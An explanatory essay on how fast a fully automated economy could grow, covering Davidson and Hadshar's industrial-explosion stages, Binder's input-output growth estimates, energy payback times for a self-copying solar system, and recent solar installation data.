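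Land once limited growth much as labour does now. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes research on the Industrial Revolution, when population, wages and capital all grew quickly but land rents stayed almost flat. The paper takes this as a sign that the economy had come to depend less on land, probably because coal and steam replaced firewood and animals. This supports the idea that replacing a scarce input can speed up growth, though economies grew by only a few per cent a year during the Industrial Revolution.

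### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical production to speed up later than AI research, because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather and factories take longer to build than AI systems take to train. They divide the process into three stages.

| Stage | Who or what does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | A one-time rise in output of about 10 times |
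| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Doubling in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Machines that build at the atomic scale | Doubling in days or weeks |

In the stage of AI-directed human labour, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could monitor and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the increase in output by multiplying three gains. Bringing average workers up to the level of the best would double output, running every firm as well as the best firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. Together these gains would increase output 12-fold, which they round to 10.

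These gains probably overlap, since the best firms do well partly by employing good workers. Output also depends on equipment. Binder's figures, given below, imply that running every plant around the clock would only about double what existing machines produce. A tenfold rise would therefore require years of building as well as better instructions.

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how fast autonomous robot factories could grow. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, so it took them about two years to produce as much value as their capital was worth. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. The second method starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night. It would replace $240,000 of labour a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories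 lengthens this to a year or two, but cheaper labour in robot-making shortens it again to about a year.

Neither estimate covers the whole supply chain. Manufacturers depend on mines and power stations, which would have to double too. The world's number of industrial robots last took six years to double, although solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years while demand was strong.

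Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as manufacturers gain experience. Based on past cost reductions in other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the cost of a robot halved, which would double the growth rate. If the first doubling took a year and the pace doubled after every three doublings, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. If this pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit within six years, so physical limits would have to end the growth.

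Davidson and Hadshar continue the trend until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 100 watts each, that is 10¹⁴ robots using 10¹⁶ watts, which is Type I power. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots exist now, so their number would have grown a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. By then, the doubling time would be a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fell.

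The last figure is absurd, and the others are doubtful because the rest of the economy has much less room to grow. The energy supply is only nine doublings short of Type I. If the cost of energy equipment halved with every three doublings, the supply's doubling time would fall eightfold over those nine, from a year to about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other equipment could limit the growth in robots if its cost fell more slowly than theirs.

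The nanotechnology estimate is based on how fast living things reproduce. Small things are usually quicker to build, and some bacteria double in hours, though they are too simple to rebuild an economy. Two fruit flies can become 202 in eight days, and rats can double their numbers in about six weeks. These rates are upper limits. Flies and rats multiply quickly because other organisms have already made their food, whereas a self-sufficient economy would also have to mine its own ore and generate its own power. A later summary, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, calls the nanotechnology stage "atomically precise manufacturing", though nobody has yet built such a system.

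### A two-industry example

Binder's estimates follow the supply chain using input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. In 1945, Leontief used them to predict American demand for steel in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the fastest growth that an economy modeled this way could sustain.

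A hypothetical economy makes only steel and machines, with no human workers. Making a dollar of steel a year uses up 20 cents of steel and requires $1.50 of installed machines. Making a dollar of machines a year uses up 40 cents of steel and requires 50 cents of installed machines. A tenth of the machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes $100 of machines a year. Making them uses up $40 of steel. Steelmakers also use a fifth of their own output, so they must produce $50. The steelworks need $75 of machines and the machine factories need $50, a total stock of $125. Replacing worn-out machines takes $12.50 a year, which leaves $87.50 of new ones. That is 70% of the stock, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 70% a year and doubles in about one year.

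Now suppose this economy also needs ten cents' worth of robots for each dollar of annual output, and robots take the same inputs as other machines. The $150 of total output requires $15 of robots, so the stock rises to $140 and growth falls to 0.61 a year. If human workers ran the machines and their number stayed fixed, most of the $87.50 of new machines would stand idle.

With more industries, the same calculation becomes

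x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. A holds the materials and services used up per dollar of output, D holds the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B holds the buildings and equipment each industry needs. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest g that satisfies the equation with every industry producing a positive amount. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can grow that fast.

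### What each cost does to the growth rate

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies this method to 398 American industries as they operated in 2017. It adds public roads, water systems and electric utilities to the equipment that private companies own. It assumes no new technology apart from the AI and robots that replace workers.

The table shows the annual growth rate, with the doubling time in brackets, as Binder adds each cost to the ones above it. Emergency use means plants run day and night, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance. The last column assumes they never stop, so an automated economy would probably fall between these two cases.

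| Costs included | Current use of plant | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 year) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery lags | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (9 months) |
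| Consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

**Robots and computing.** Binder prices a robot body at $30,000. Working around the clock, it replaces about four full-time workers and pays for itself in six weeks. An AI server costs $425,000, including its share of a data centre, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

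In the study, a tenfold increase in these costs cuts the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.33 per year and raises the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, if plant is used as much as it is today. Binder's article, however, says that such an increase would not significantly affect growth. Robots and data centres would still make up a small part of the economy. Most of the growth comes from heavy industry, with machinery rising from 1.1% to 17% of output and construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%.

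**Mining.** As miners use up the best deposits, they need more equipment to produce each tonne of metal. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's equipment would take roughly as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that this doubling would lower the copper content of ore from about 0.5% today to 0.37%. In an economy ten times larger than today's, it would fall to 0.15%, and mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper. But metal mining is such a small part of industry that worse ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

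Oil matters more, because doubling today's stock of equipment would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the about 1,500 billion barrels that remain recoverable. If extracting oil and gas took five times as much capital, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 a year.

**Lags.** A factory produces nothing while robots are building it. In the two-industry example, a half-year wait before new machines started work would cut growth from 0.70 to 0.52 a year. Binder assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of building. Most factories now take one to two years to build, although Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. If the average wait for buildings were two years, growth at emergency use would fall from 0.79 to about 0.48, not counting any extra mining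 costs.

**Consumption.** People would want some of the output for themselves. Binder uses a standard economic formula for how much a society would save:

g = (r − ρ)/η

Here r is the growth rate with everything reinvested, ρ is how much people discount the future each year, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. The figures in the table match a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5, which means reinvesting a little over half of output. Binder thinks competition could push this share higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year with everything reinvested, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be producing twice as much as the second after two years.

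### Growth without fossil fuels

An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants take more equipment to build. Assuming projected 2030 costs and emergency use of industrial plant, Binder finds growth rates of 0.45 a year for solar power with four hours of battery storage and 0.50 for nuclear, compared with 0.79 for today's energy mix.

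None of these three figures includes lags. By a rough approximation, adding the table's lags would lower the solar figure to about 0.40 a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years. With the same consumption as in the table, the doubling time would be about 3.5 years. Binder's headline range of 0.59 to 0.95 is meant to cover the switch away from fossil fuels by doubling mining and fuel costs, but the explicit electric cases suggest doubling those costs isn't enough.

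Even the solar case is optimistic. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage would not make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed. The figures also leave out extra transmission lines.

### How long the change would take

Today's economy could not grow this fast immediately because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the second part of the study, estimates how long it would take to shift production towards machines.

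It begins with a simple case in which investors put a fixed share f of today's output into a separate automated sector. If that sector grows at rate g and needs k dollars of capital per dollar of annual output, it matches the existing economy after

T = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/f)

Investing 13% of output would double the economy in about five years, and investing 0.1% would double it in about twelve. The share invested makes so little difference because the automated sector soon grows mostly by reinvesting its own output.

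The full model covers 71 groups of industries and keeps everyone's consumption at or above today's level. Machinery output doubles within months because the industry starts small and receives much of the new investment. Electricity and other utilities grow more slowly because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. Even with no lags, full reinvestment and plants run at emergency levels, utility output takes 2.4 years to double. With half of output reinvested and a half-year lag, utility output doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3.

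Reinvesting more than about 70% makes no difference at first, because the industries that make machines can't expand any faster. Scrapping offices and shops for parts would save only a few months. In the version without lags, the number of robots passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions after eight.

If the whole world started at 20 TW and doubled its power in 4.3 years, then again in 2.3 years, and then every 2.2 years, it would reach Type I power about 22 years after full automation. At the slower solar pace, it would take at least 31 years. Both estimates assume that the world could find room for the power plants and get rid of the heat, and that nobody invented anything better.

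### Production methods for cheap labour

Companies chose today's production methods when workers were expensive and growth was slow, and Binder argues that growth would be considerably faster if those methods changed. Part 3 of the study puts the maximum growth rate at 1 to 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months, with only the methods that companies use now or have used in the past.

The most certain gain comes from leaving out things that only human workers need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. This raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, with the faster construction that AI might allow. Three further changes bring it to between 1.28 and 1.41:

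- AI manages average factories more like the best ones, which produce about 50% more from the same inputs. Binder counts only a third of that gap as something AI could close.
- Builders make cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because almost all of its working life comes when it is a negligible part of the total.
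- Factories use more labour and less equipment, since robots and computing would cost about 8% of today's wages.

The estimates for cheaper equipment are particularly uncertain because Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, supplied the limits on how much cheaper designers could make each type, without measurements to support them.

Older American production methods are another way to use cheap labour. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people per tonne than a modern one but needed less equipment. The growth rate implied by the tables has more than halved since 1947 because companies kept replacing workers with machines. Binder allowed the model to use methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for goods that have stayed comparable. With only goods measured in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and without what human workers need, growth reaches 1.12 a year. Adding less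 comparable goods, better management and shorter-lived equipment raises it to between 1.69 and 1.84.

These rates assume that all output is reinvested and don't include the cost of depleting resources. They also depend on fossil fuels. Before accounting for lags, an economy that didn't have to provide offices or meet other human needs could grow at a rate of 1.15 a year on today's energy mix but only 0.48 on present-day solar panels, so the gains from the other improvements would depend largely on the energy supply.

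### Objections to the calculation

Binder's calculation makes a strong case that an economy using existing production methods could double every year or two if machines did all the work. It doesn't show that such growth will happen. Vasco Grilo, who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), comments that the analyses "say very little about its likelihood". Binder partly agrees, describing the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit prediction that full automation won't happen.

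The tables record dollars instead of tonnes, and prices would change enormously, but this wouldn't affect the calculated growth rate if each industry made one uniform product. If steel doubled in price in the two-industry example, a dollar's worth would be half as much steel and need half as many machines to make, so the economy would still grow at 0.70 a year. Real industries mix cheap and expensive goods, so a shortage of one product could slow growth without showing in the totals.

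Advanced computer chips are the most likely example. One reader of Binder's study argued that doubling chip output every year would be hard because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the equipment needed and that higher investment could make up for long waits, but conceded that grouping chips into a larger category might obscure the problem. Binder also accepted that growth could slow considerably if AI needed 1,000 times more computing than assumed. Older types of chip might be easier to scale up, but it is unclear whether they could run the necessary AI.

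Measuring the growth in dollars would be a more serious mistake. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, the economist Philip Trammell says that "real GDP is not a quantity", and that new goods can change how it relates to people's choices. Binder forecasts physical output for a similar reason. Goods that machines could make without limit would become very cheap, so steel production could rise a thousandfold without GDP rising as much.

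The estimate assumes fixed production methods, so it could be too high or too low. Better methods would speed up growth, while poorer ores and the switch from fossil fuels would slow it down. Leontief's success with steel covered only five years, during which the economy changed far less than it would in several doublings. The tables also include no limit on land, which is reasonable for the first few doublings but not for a petawatt of solar power.

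Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, so American industries would have to make everything the country now imports. This is realistic for the whole world, which has no one to trade with, but a single country might lack some of the necessary skills or materials. Binder's estimates for other rich countries are similar. Coarser data for 18 rich countries give free-labour rates from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. These exclude Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable. Binder could not find reliable figures for China, the world's largest manufacturer, but expects its rate to be somewhat higher because it uses more labour.

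### Other models of full automation

Economists have reached similar conclusions with much simpler models. If machines can do all the work, output is proportional to the stock of capital, and

growth rate = share reinvested × output per dollar of capital − rate of wear

The two-industry economy makes $100 of machines a year from $125 of capital, or $0.80 per dollar of capital. A tenth of the capital wears out each year. If the economy reinvests everything it makes, its capital grows at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, or 70% a year. If it reinvests half, its capital grows at 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, or 30% a year. Growth falls by more than half because the economy still has to replace the same share of worn-out machines.

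*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, describes outcomes ranging from slower growth to a permanently higher growth rate or continuous acceleration. Binder's fixed-technology model produces a permanently higher rate. In the fastest case, which Trammell and Korinek call a "Type II growth explosion" (unrelated to Type II on the Kardashev scale), output would become infinite in a finite time. The fall in robot costs that Davidson and Hadshar describe would lead to such an explosion if it continued forever, but physical limits rule that out.

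In a later version, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automating research, whereas automating research alone might not. This supports Binder's emphasis on machines that can copy themselves, although research could still make them much better at it.

Models that include research give a reason growth might keep accelerating. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, sets out the usual reasoning. Twice as many workers and machines can make twice as many goods, but they can also produce more ideas, which everyone can use without using them up, so output more than doubles. Slow human population growth has limited this effect, but factories could keep adding AI researchers and robots.

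Epoch AI, a research organisation, built a model called GATE that includes the period before full automation. It links spending on chips and research to the share of tasks AI can do, and then to saving and investment. According to *Techno Prophets Try Macroeconomics*, an economics podcast, GATE's default scenario has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, several times faster than in any year on record. That date depends on how quickly AI learns to do each task. Binder avoids predicting this by starting from full automation.

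## How fast could the energy supply copy itself?

A solar power system designed to reproduce quickly could double every two or three weeks, according to an engineering estimate by Damon Binder. That is the fastest rate physically possible for a design nobody has built. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so an economy running on them could double every eight months at best. The world's solar capacity has recently taken two to three years to double, and its growth slowed sharply in 2026.

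### Energy payback time

A solar panel's embodied energy is the energy needed to make it from raw resources. Its energy payback time is how long it takes to deliver that much energy. A panel that takes 60 megajoules (MJ, or million joules) to make and delivers 2 MJ a day has an energy payback time of 30 days.

Suppose all the output goes into making more panels. In each payback time T, every panel supplies enough energy for one new panel, so the fleet can grow at a continuous rate of at most

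g = 1/T

If T is one year, g is 1.0 a year and doubling takes at least 0.69 years, or about eight months, even with free labour. Doubling can take less time than payback because new panels help power the production of more panels.

Binder reports that energy payback times are around a year across today's methods of energy production, including large silicon solar farms. For gas and nuclear plants, such figures cover the equipment and the fuel supply chain but not the heat in the fuel. Many studies count solar electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy a power station would have burned to generate it, which makes the payback time look two or three times shorter. In an economy without fuel-burning power stations, payback should be calculated from the electricity alone.

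Other industries have payback times too. A steelworks and the machines that supply it contain steel, for example. Binder used the American input-output tables to calculate how long each industry needs to make enough of its own product to replace its equipment, assuming that machines do all the work.

| Industry | Payback with today's energy mix | Payback if everything runs on solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
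| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 19 months |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Electricity generation has a short payback time today partly because furnaces and trucks burn fuel directly, so building a power station takes little electricity. In an all-electric economy, power plants must also supply that energy, and solar farms need a lot of equipment for each unit of electricity they produce. Generation alone then limits growth to 0.64 a year, which is the main reason the whole economy's limit is only 0.48, as given earlier.

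Better power plants would therefore make a solar economy grow much faster, but only up to a limit. Even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate with today's other methods would be about 1.5 a year, compared with 1.15 on the present energy mix. The economy would still take five and a half months to double because it would have to build machine tools and steelworks.

### The energy in materials

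Engineers can shorten the energy payback time by making materials with less energy or by using less material. Thermodynamics limits the first approach. For example, separating iron from the oxygen in its ore takes a minimum amount of energy, the Gibbs free energy, whatever the process. Steel production now takes about 13 MJ per kilogram, compared with a minimum of 6.6. Aluminium takes 76, compared with a minimum of 29, and polyethylene takes 28, compared with 17.5.

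Part of the gap comes from counting the fuel burned to generate electricity. The best iron and aluminium plants are already within a factor of about two of the floor, and decades of work have barely moved them closer. Copper's floor is below zero because its sulphide ores release energy when they react with oxygen. Producing copper still takes 37 MJ per kilogram because miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

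Using less material can reduce the energy needed to make a solar panel much more than switching materials can. Most of the materials in a panel differ by a factor of ten or so in embodied energy per kilogram, but one layer can be thousands of times thinner than another that does a similar job.

### A solar system built to last one year

Binder's design, the basis for the earlier estimates of mineral needs, uses just enough material for each part to work for a year. Today's panels last 25 years or more, and most of their weight is protective material. In an economy that doubled every month, the number of panels would grow 4,000-fold in a year, so losing the year-old ones would hardly matter.

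Binder chose solar power partly because fossil fuels would run out and warm the climate. At the physical limit, nuclear plants could also generate the energy used to build them within days or weeks, but they are large and slow to build.

The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass-covered panel. Robots unroll it on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One absorbs visible light and the other near-infrared. The perovskite accounts for 7% of the film's embodied energy, the plastic for nearly half, and a coating that keeps out water for almost a third.

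Each square metre of film takes 4.1 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts at a sunny site. At that rate, it takes about 28 hours to generate the energy used to make the panel alone.

That figure leaves out the energy in the oil or gas used to make the plastic. Burning polyethylene releases about 46 MJ per kilogram, so making it from carbon dioxide and water would take at least that much energy. At 50% efficiency, the time the panel needs to generate the energy used to make it would double to about two and a half days.

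Copper cables carry the current to a converter at the centre of each hectare, which raises the voltage for transmission. The cables add 0.5 MJ per square metre of panel, and the converters add 1.4 MJ. Binder uses silicon switches because crystals of silicon carbide, a better material, grow too slowly. Using silicon makes the converter's iron core 2.7 times heavier. The design assumes 66 MJ per kilogram for the switches, which looks too low, since purifying and crystallising silicon now takes roughly 300 MJ per kilogram. Using the higher figure would add about six hours to the payback, and making the crystals into switches would add more.

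Iron-air batteries store energy by turning iron ore into metallic iron, and release it as the iron rusts. Iron ore takes very little energy to mine, so making the batteries takes only 3.8 MJ for each MJ they can deliver. Lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material. The table below includes the extra panels needed to make up for the low efficiency of iron-air batteries.

Aluminium lines on steel towers carry the power to where people or machines use it. A higher voltage reduces the aluminium needed but requires heavier towers. Binder finds the best compromise at about plus and minus 500,000 volts relative to the ground. A line 1,000 kilometres long adds more to the payback time than the panels, converters and batteries combined.

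| Parts included | Embodied energy per watt delivered | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Panel | 0.10 MJ | 1.2 days |
| Panel, cables and converters | 0.15 MJ | 1.7 days |
| The same with about 12 hours of storage | 0.37 MJ | 4.3 days |
| The same with a 1,000 km line | 0.90 MJ | 10.4 days |
| Complete system, materials at the thermodynamic floor | 0.30 MJ | 3.4 days |

On a 1,000-kilometre line, batteries save more energy than it takes to make them. Without them, the line has to carry the midday peak and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor, so the payback time rises to 12.3 days. Over short distances, it is quicker to leave out the batteries and work only in daylight.

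Twelve hours of storage covers the night but not a week of cloud. In Patel's podcast interview *China is killing the US on energy*, Casey Handmer, who founded a company that makes fuel from solar electricity, estimates what a data centre would need to run 99.99% of the time on solar power alone. He allows 24 hours of batteries and 2.5 times as many panels as would be needed if sunlight were always average. Adding those margins to Binder's system without the long line would raise its payback from 4.3 days to about ten. Factories that could shut down in bad weather would need less backup, but shutting them down would also slow growth.

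### Adding delays and factories

Payback times leave out when the energy is spent. If an economy doubles every ten days, a joule spent ten days before a panel starts work could have become two joules by then. With an average wait of τ between spending the energy and switching on the system, the fastest growth rate satisfies

g × T × e^(gτ) = 1

For the complete system, T is 10.4 days and the wait, τ, is 2.4 days. Without the wait, the growth rate g would be 0.096 a day, giving a doubling time of 7.2 days. The wait lowers g to 0.080 a day and lengthens the doubling time to 8.7 days.

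Binder gets such a short delay by assuming that all the factories are in one place, robots work around the clock and no material is stored in a warehouse. Some delay is unavoidable because a solar field finished at sunset produces nothing until morning.

Factories also take energy to build. Building an aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 trillion joules, while making a year's worth of aluminium in it takes 62 trillion. The energy used to make the aluminium therefore matches the energy used to build the cell after about 16 days, which Binder calls the cell's breakeven time. Today's smelters run for decades, so the energy used to build them adds little to each tonne. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, the average machine is about three weeks old and has made very little over which to spread that energy.

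Including the factories changes the limit to

g × (T₀ + gK) = 1

T₀ is the payback time without factories, which is 10.4 days for the complete system. Binder calculates K by multiplying each process's contribution to T₀ by its breakeven time and adding the results. For the complete system, K is 154 days squared, and the equation gives a growth rate of 0.054 a day. At that rate, factories add 8.3 days to the payback time, bringing it to 18.7 days. The system doubles in 13 days, or 16 with delays.

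| Design | Payback without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local use, daylight only | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Local use, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, daylight only | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

The estimate assumes extremely short construction times of two to three weeks for most plants, starting from raw materials, and up to five weeks for the hottest furnaces. If every plant took 168 days, as Tesla's Shanghai factory did, the complete system would double in about 32 days. Binder gets the same figure, before adding delays, by assuming the factories have as much equipment as today's industries use. The estimate of a few weeks therefore holds up fairly well if factories are heavier or take longer to build,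 but the exact number of days changes.

Living things can copy themselves faster, but they can't generate electricity or send it across a continent. Machines built at the atomic scale would still need batteries and power lines if they used energy at night or far from where they collected it. Binder thinks such machines might double in several days if they did everything locally.

### What nobody has shown to work

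All these doubling times are upper limits on the speed of growth because the calculation includes only the energy system and the factories that build it. They also exclude the time needed to develop the technology. Binder allows for decades of engineering advances before anyone builds the first copy.

Perovskite breaks down in moisture, heat and light. In Crownhart's article for MIT Technology Review, Joseph Berry, who leads perovskite research at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, says that as a scientist "I don't have the data" to vouch for the material's stability. A weak source, Live in the Future's *647 Gigawatts of Solar Were Installed in 2025* (2026), reports that perovskites in the field lose 7% to 8% of their output every month.

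Even losses that large would not ruin the design. Over a one-year life, a panel's output would average about two-thirds of its initial level. In a fleet that doubled every 16 days, most panels would be too young to have lost much. However, the panels would be thin, cheap and stapled to the ground, so they would have to survive with less protection than test cells have in a laboratory. Manufacturers also have little experience of making perovskite panels at scale. Live in the Future (2026) puts the world's capacity to make them at about 0.1 gigawatts (GW, or billion watts) a year, so that capacity would have to double 13 times to match the solar capacity installed in 2025.

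Silicon could replace perovskite, though copying would be slower. In the 2023 essay *Radical Energy Abundance*, Handmer imagines a panel with 50 thousandths of a millimetre of silicon on a plastic backing, or about 116 grams of silicon per square metre. If silicon takes 300 MJ per kilogram to make, it would add roughly ten days to the time the panel needs to generate the energy used to make it. The complete system would still generate the energy used to make it within weeks. Making silicon that thin without wasting much of it would be another challenge.

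The batteries use a catalyst made of iron, nitrogen and carbon to help them take in oxygen from the air. Researchers have shown that it works for hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. Replacing it with a simpler catalyst would lower the battery's efficiency from 55% to about 50%, so this problem is less serious than a panel failure.

Replacing everything each year would be harder once growth stopped. A system with an energy payback time of 10.4 days and a life of one year uses about 3% of its output to replace itself. At a petawatt, that is 28 TW, more than humanity uses today. Robots would have to lay about a square kilometre of new film every second and collect more than three billion tonnes of old film a year.

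Binder accepts that chips and robots, which have longer supply chains, could also grow more slowly than the power supply. Handmer expects advanced chips to remain the hardest thing to make. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* raised a different problem, calculating that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Electronics makers would use less gold as its price rose, but might not find substitutes within a few weeks.

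The detailed figures need independent checking. Binder developed the system with help from Claude, which also sized the factories and estimated their construction times. Comparing ten processes with similar American industries gives some reassurance, as most of the proposed plants would take between a sixth of the usual time and the full usual time to break even on energy. The largest exception is transport, where Binder's trucks break even 19 times faster than today's fleet, mainly because they run continuously.

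Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes Binder's study as the only public example that comes to mind of work combining detailed engineering of a future technology with explicit assumptions about AI. It notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used physics to show in 1903 that rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. It also acknowledges that its examples were chosen from successes, and that the record might look much worse with all the failures included. Tsiolkovsky's case supports using physics to find out what is possible, but the 41-year wait is a good reason not to treat the answer as a forecast.

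### Solar power in 2025 and 2026

People installed 17 GW of solar panels in 2010 and 698 GW in 2025, measured by peak output in full sun, according to *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (2026) from IEA PVPS, a research programme set up under the IEA. Annual installations therefore grew by an average of 28% a year.

| Year | Capacity added | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 242 GW | +40% |
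| 2023 | 465 GW | +93% |
| 2024 | 602 GW | +28% |
| 2025 | 698 GW | +16% |
| 2026 (forecasts) | 547–556 GW | About −14% |

Other counts for 2025 are lower. pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) gives an early IEA figure, and PV Tech reports 664 GW from the trade body SolarPower Europe. The counts differ partly because some Chinese statistics record what a solar farm can send to the grid, which is less than its panels can produce.

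*Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects 547 GW of new solar capacity in 2026, down from 634 GW on its own count for 2025. This would be the first annual fall for more than a decade. The research firm BloombergNEF predicted 649 GW for 2026 in August, but has since cut its forecast to 556 GW. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) attributes 73% of the cut to China, where BloombergNEF now expects installations to fall by 37%. Chinese solar farms must now sell their power on the open market, often at midday when there is already too much of it.

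Neither factory capacity nor energy currently limits how fast solar power grows. IEA PVPS estimates that the world would have to install about 1,000 GW a year to make full use of existing factories, so nearly half their capacity could stand idle in 2026. Solar farms generated about 2,800 terawatt-hours in 2025, pv magazine reports, an average of 0.32 TW, and their output grew by 27%. That is a continuous growth rate of 0.24 a year, a quarter of what a one-year energy payback would allow. Today's slowdown is therefore weak evidence of how fast robots could build solar farms, but it shows that cheap panels aren't enough to sustain growth when buyers have no use for more midday power.

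Batteries could help with that, and they are growing faster. Annual battery additions rose by about 40% in 2025 to 108 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA*, a news story about the International Energy Agency's annual review. At that rate, annual additions would double about every two years.

### How quickly solar gets cheaper

Handmer says that panel costs fall by 43% each time cumulative production doubles, which would halve them in 1.2 doublings. This rate is optimistic for the long run. Handmer's own essay gave a range of 30% to 40%, and most long-run estimates are closer to 20% or 25%, at which costs take two and a half to three doublings to halve. Davidson and Hadshar cite a table in which energy technologies in general take two to ten doublings to halve in cost.

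Recent prices seem to support the higher figure. According to IEA PVPS, panel prices in China have fallen by more than 60% since early 2023, while the world's installed capacity rose about two and a half times, a price fall of roughly 50% per doubling of capacity. But manufacturers lost nearly $5 billion from early 2024, so some of the fall came from selling below cost. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that investment in solar fell by 11.5% in 2025 while new capacity rose by over 15%, so buyers paid about 23% less per watt.

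Falling costs have not produced the growth that Handmer expected. The essay put production at about 450 GW in 2023, growing by 40% to 50% a year. At that pace, production would have reached at least 1,200 GW in 2026, more than twice the installations forecasters now expect.

### Years to a petawatt and to Type I

Installing about 550 GW in 2026 would increase the world's solar capacity by roughly 19%. The table shows how long it would take to reach a petawatt and Type I power at this rate, at solar output's 2025 growth rate of 27%, and at faster rates. The rate of 0.45 a year is Binder's estimate for an automated economy running on solar power with four hours of storage, before accounting for construction delays.

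| Growth | Doubling time | 20 TW to 1 PW | 20 TW to Type I | Solar's 0.32 TW to 1 PW | Solar's 0.32 TW to Type I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% a year | 4.0 years | 22 years | 36 years | 46 years | 60 years |
| 27% a year | 2.9 years | 16 years | 26 years | 33 years | 43 years |
| Continuous rate of 0.45 a year | 1.5 years | 9 years | 14 years | 18 years | 23 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 6 years | 9 years | 12 years | 15 years |
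| Binder's complete system | 16 days | 3 months | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months |

The columns that start from 20 TW assume that the whole energy supply grows at the given rate. Solar supplies only a small part of that energy, so it would take six years to reach 20 TW even if it doubled every year.

If solar power kept growing at 19% a year, it alone would reach the Type I level in the 2080s, even without robots. But forecasters expect annual additions to stay nearly flat, so the percentage growth would keep falling. The IEA expects 632 GW of new solar in 2030 and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW, according to Øvrebø, both below the 698 GW that IEA PVPS counted for 2025. The IEA's forecast for 2026 to 2031 totals 3.6 TW, an average of 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If installations stayed at that level and panels lasted 25 to 30 years, the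 fleet would stop growing at an average output of about 2 TW, because new panels would only replace old ones.

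## What could stop AI from bringing about such growth?

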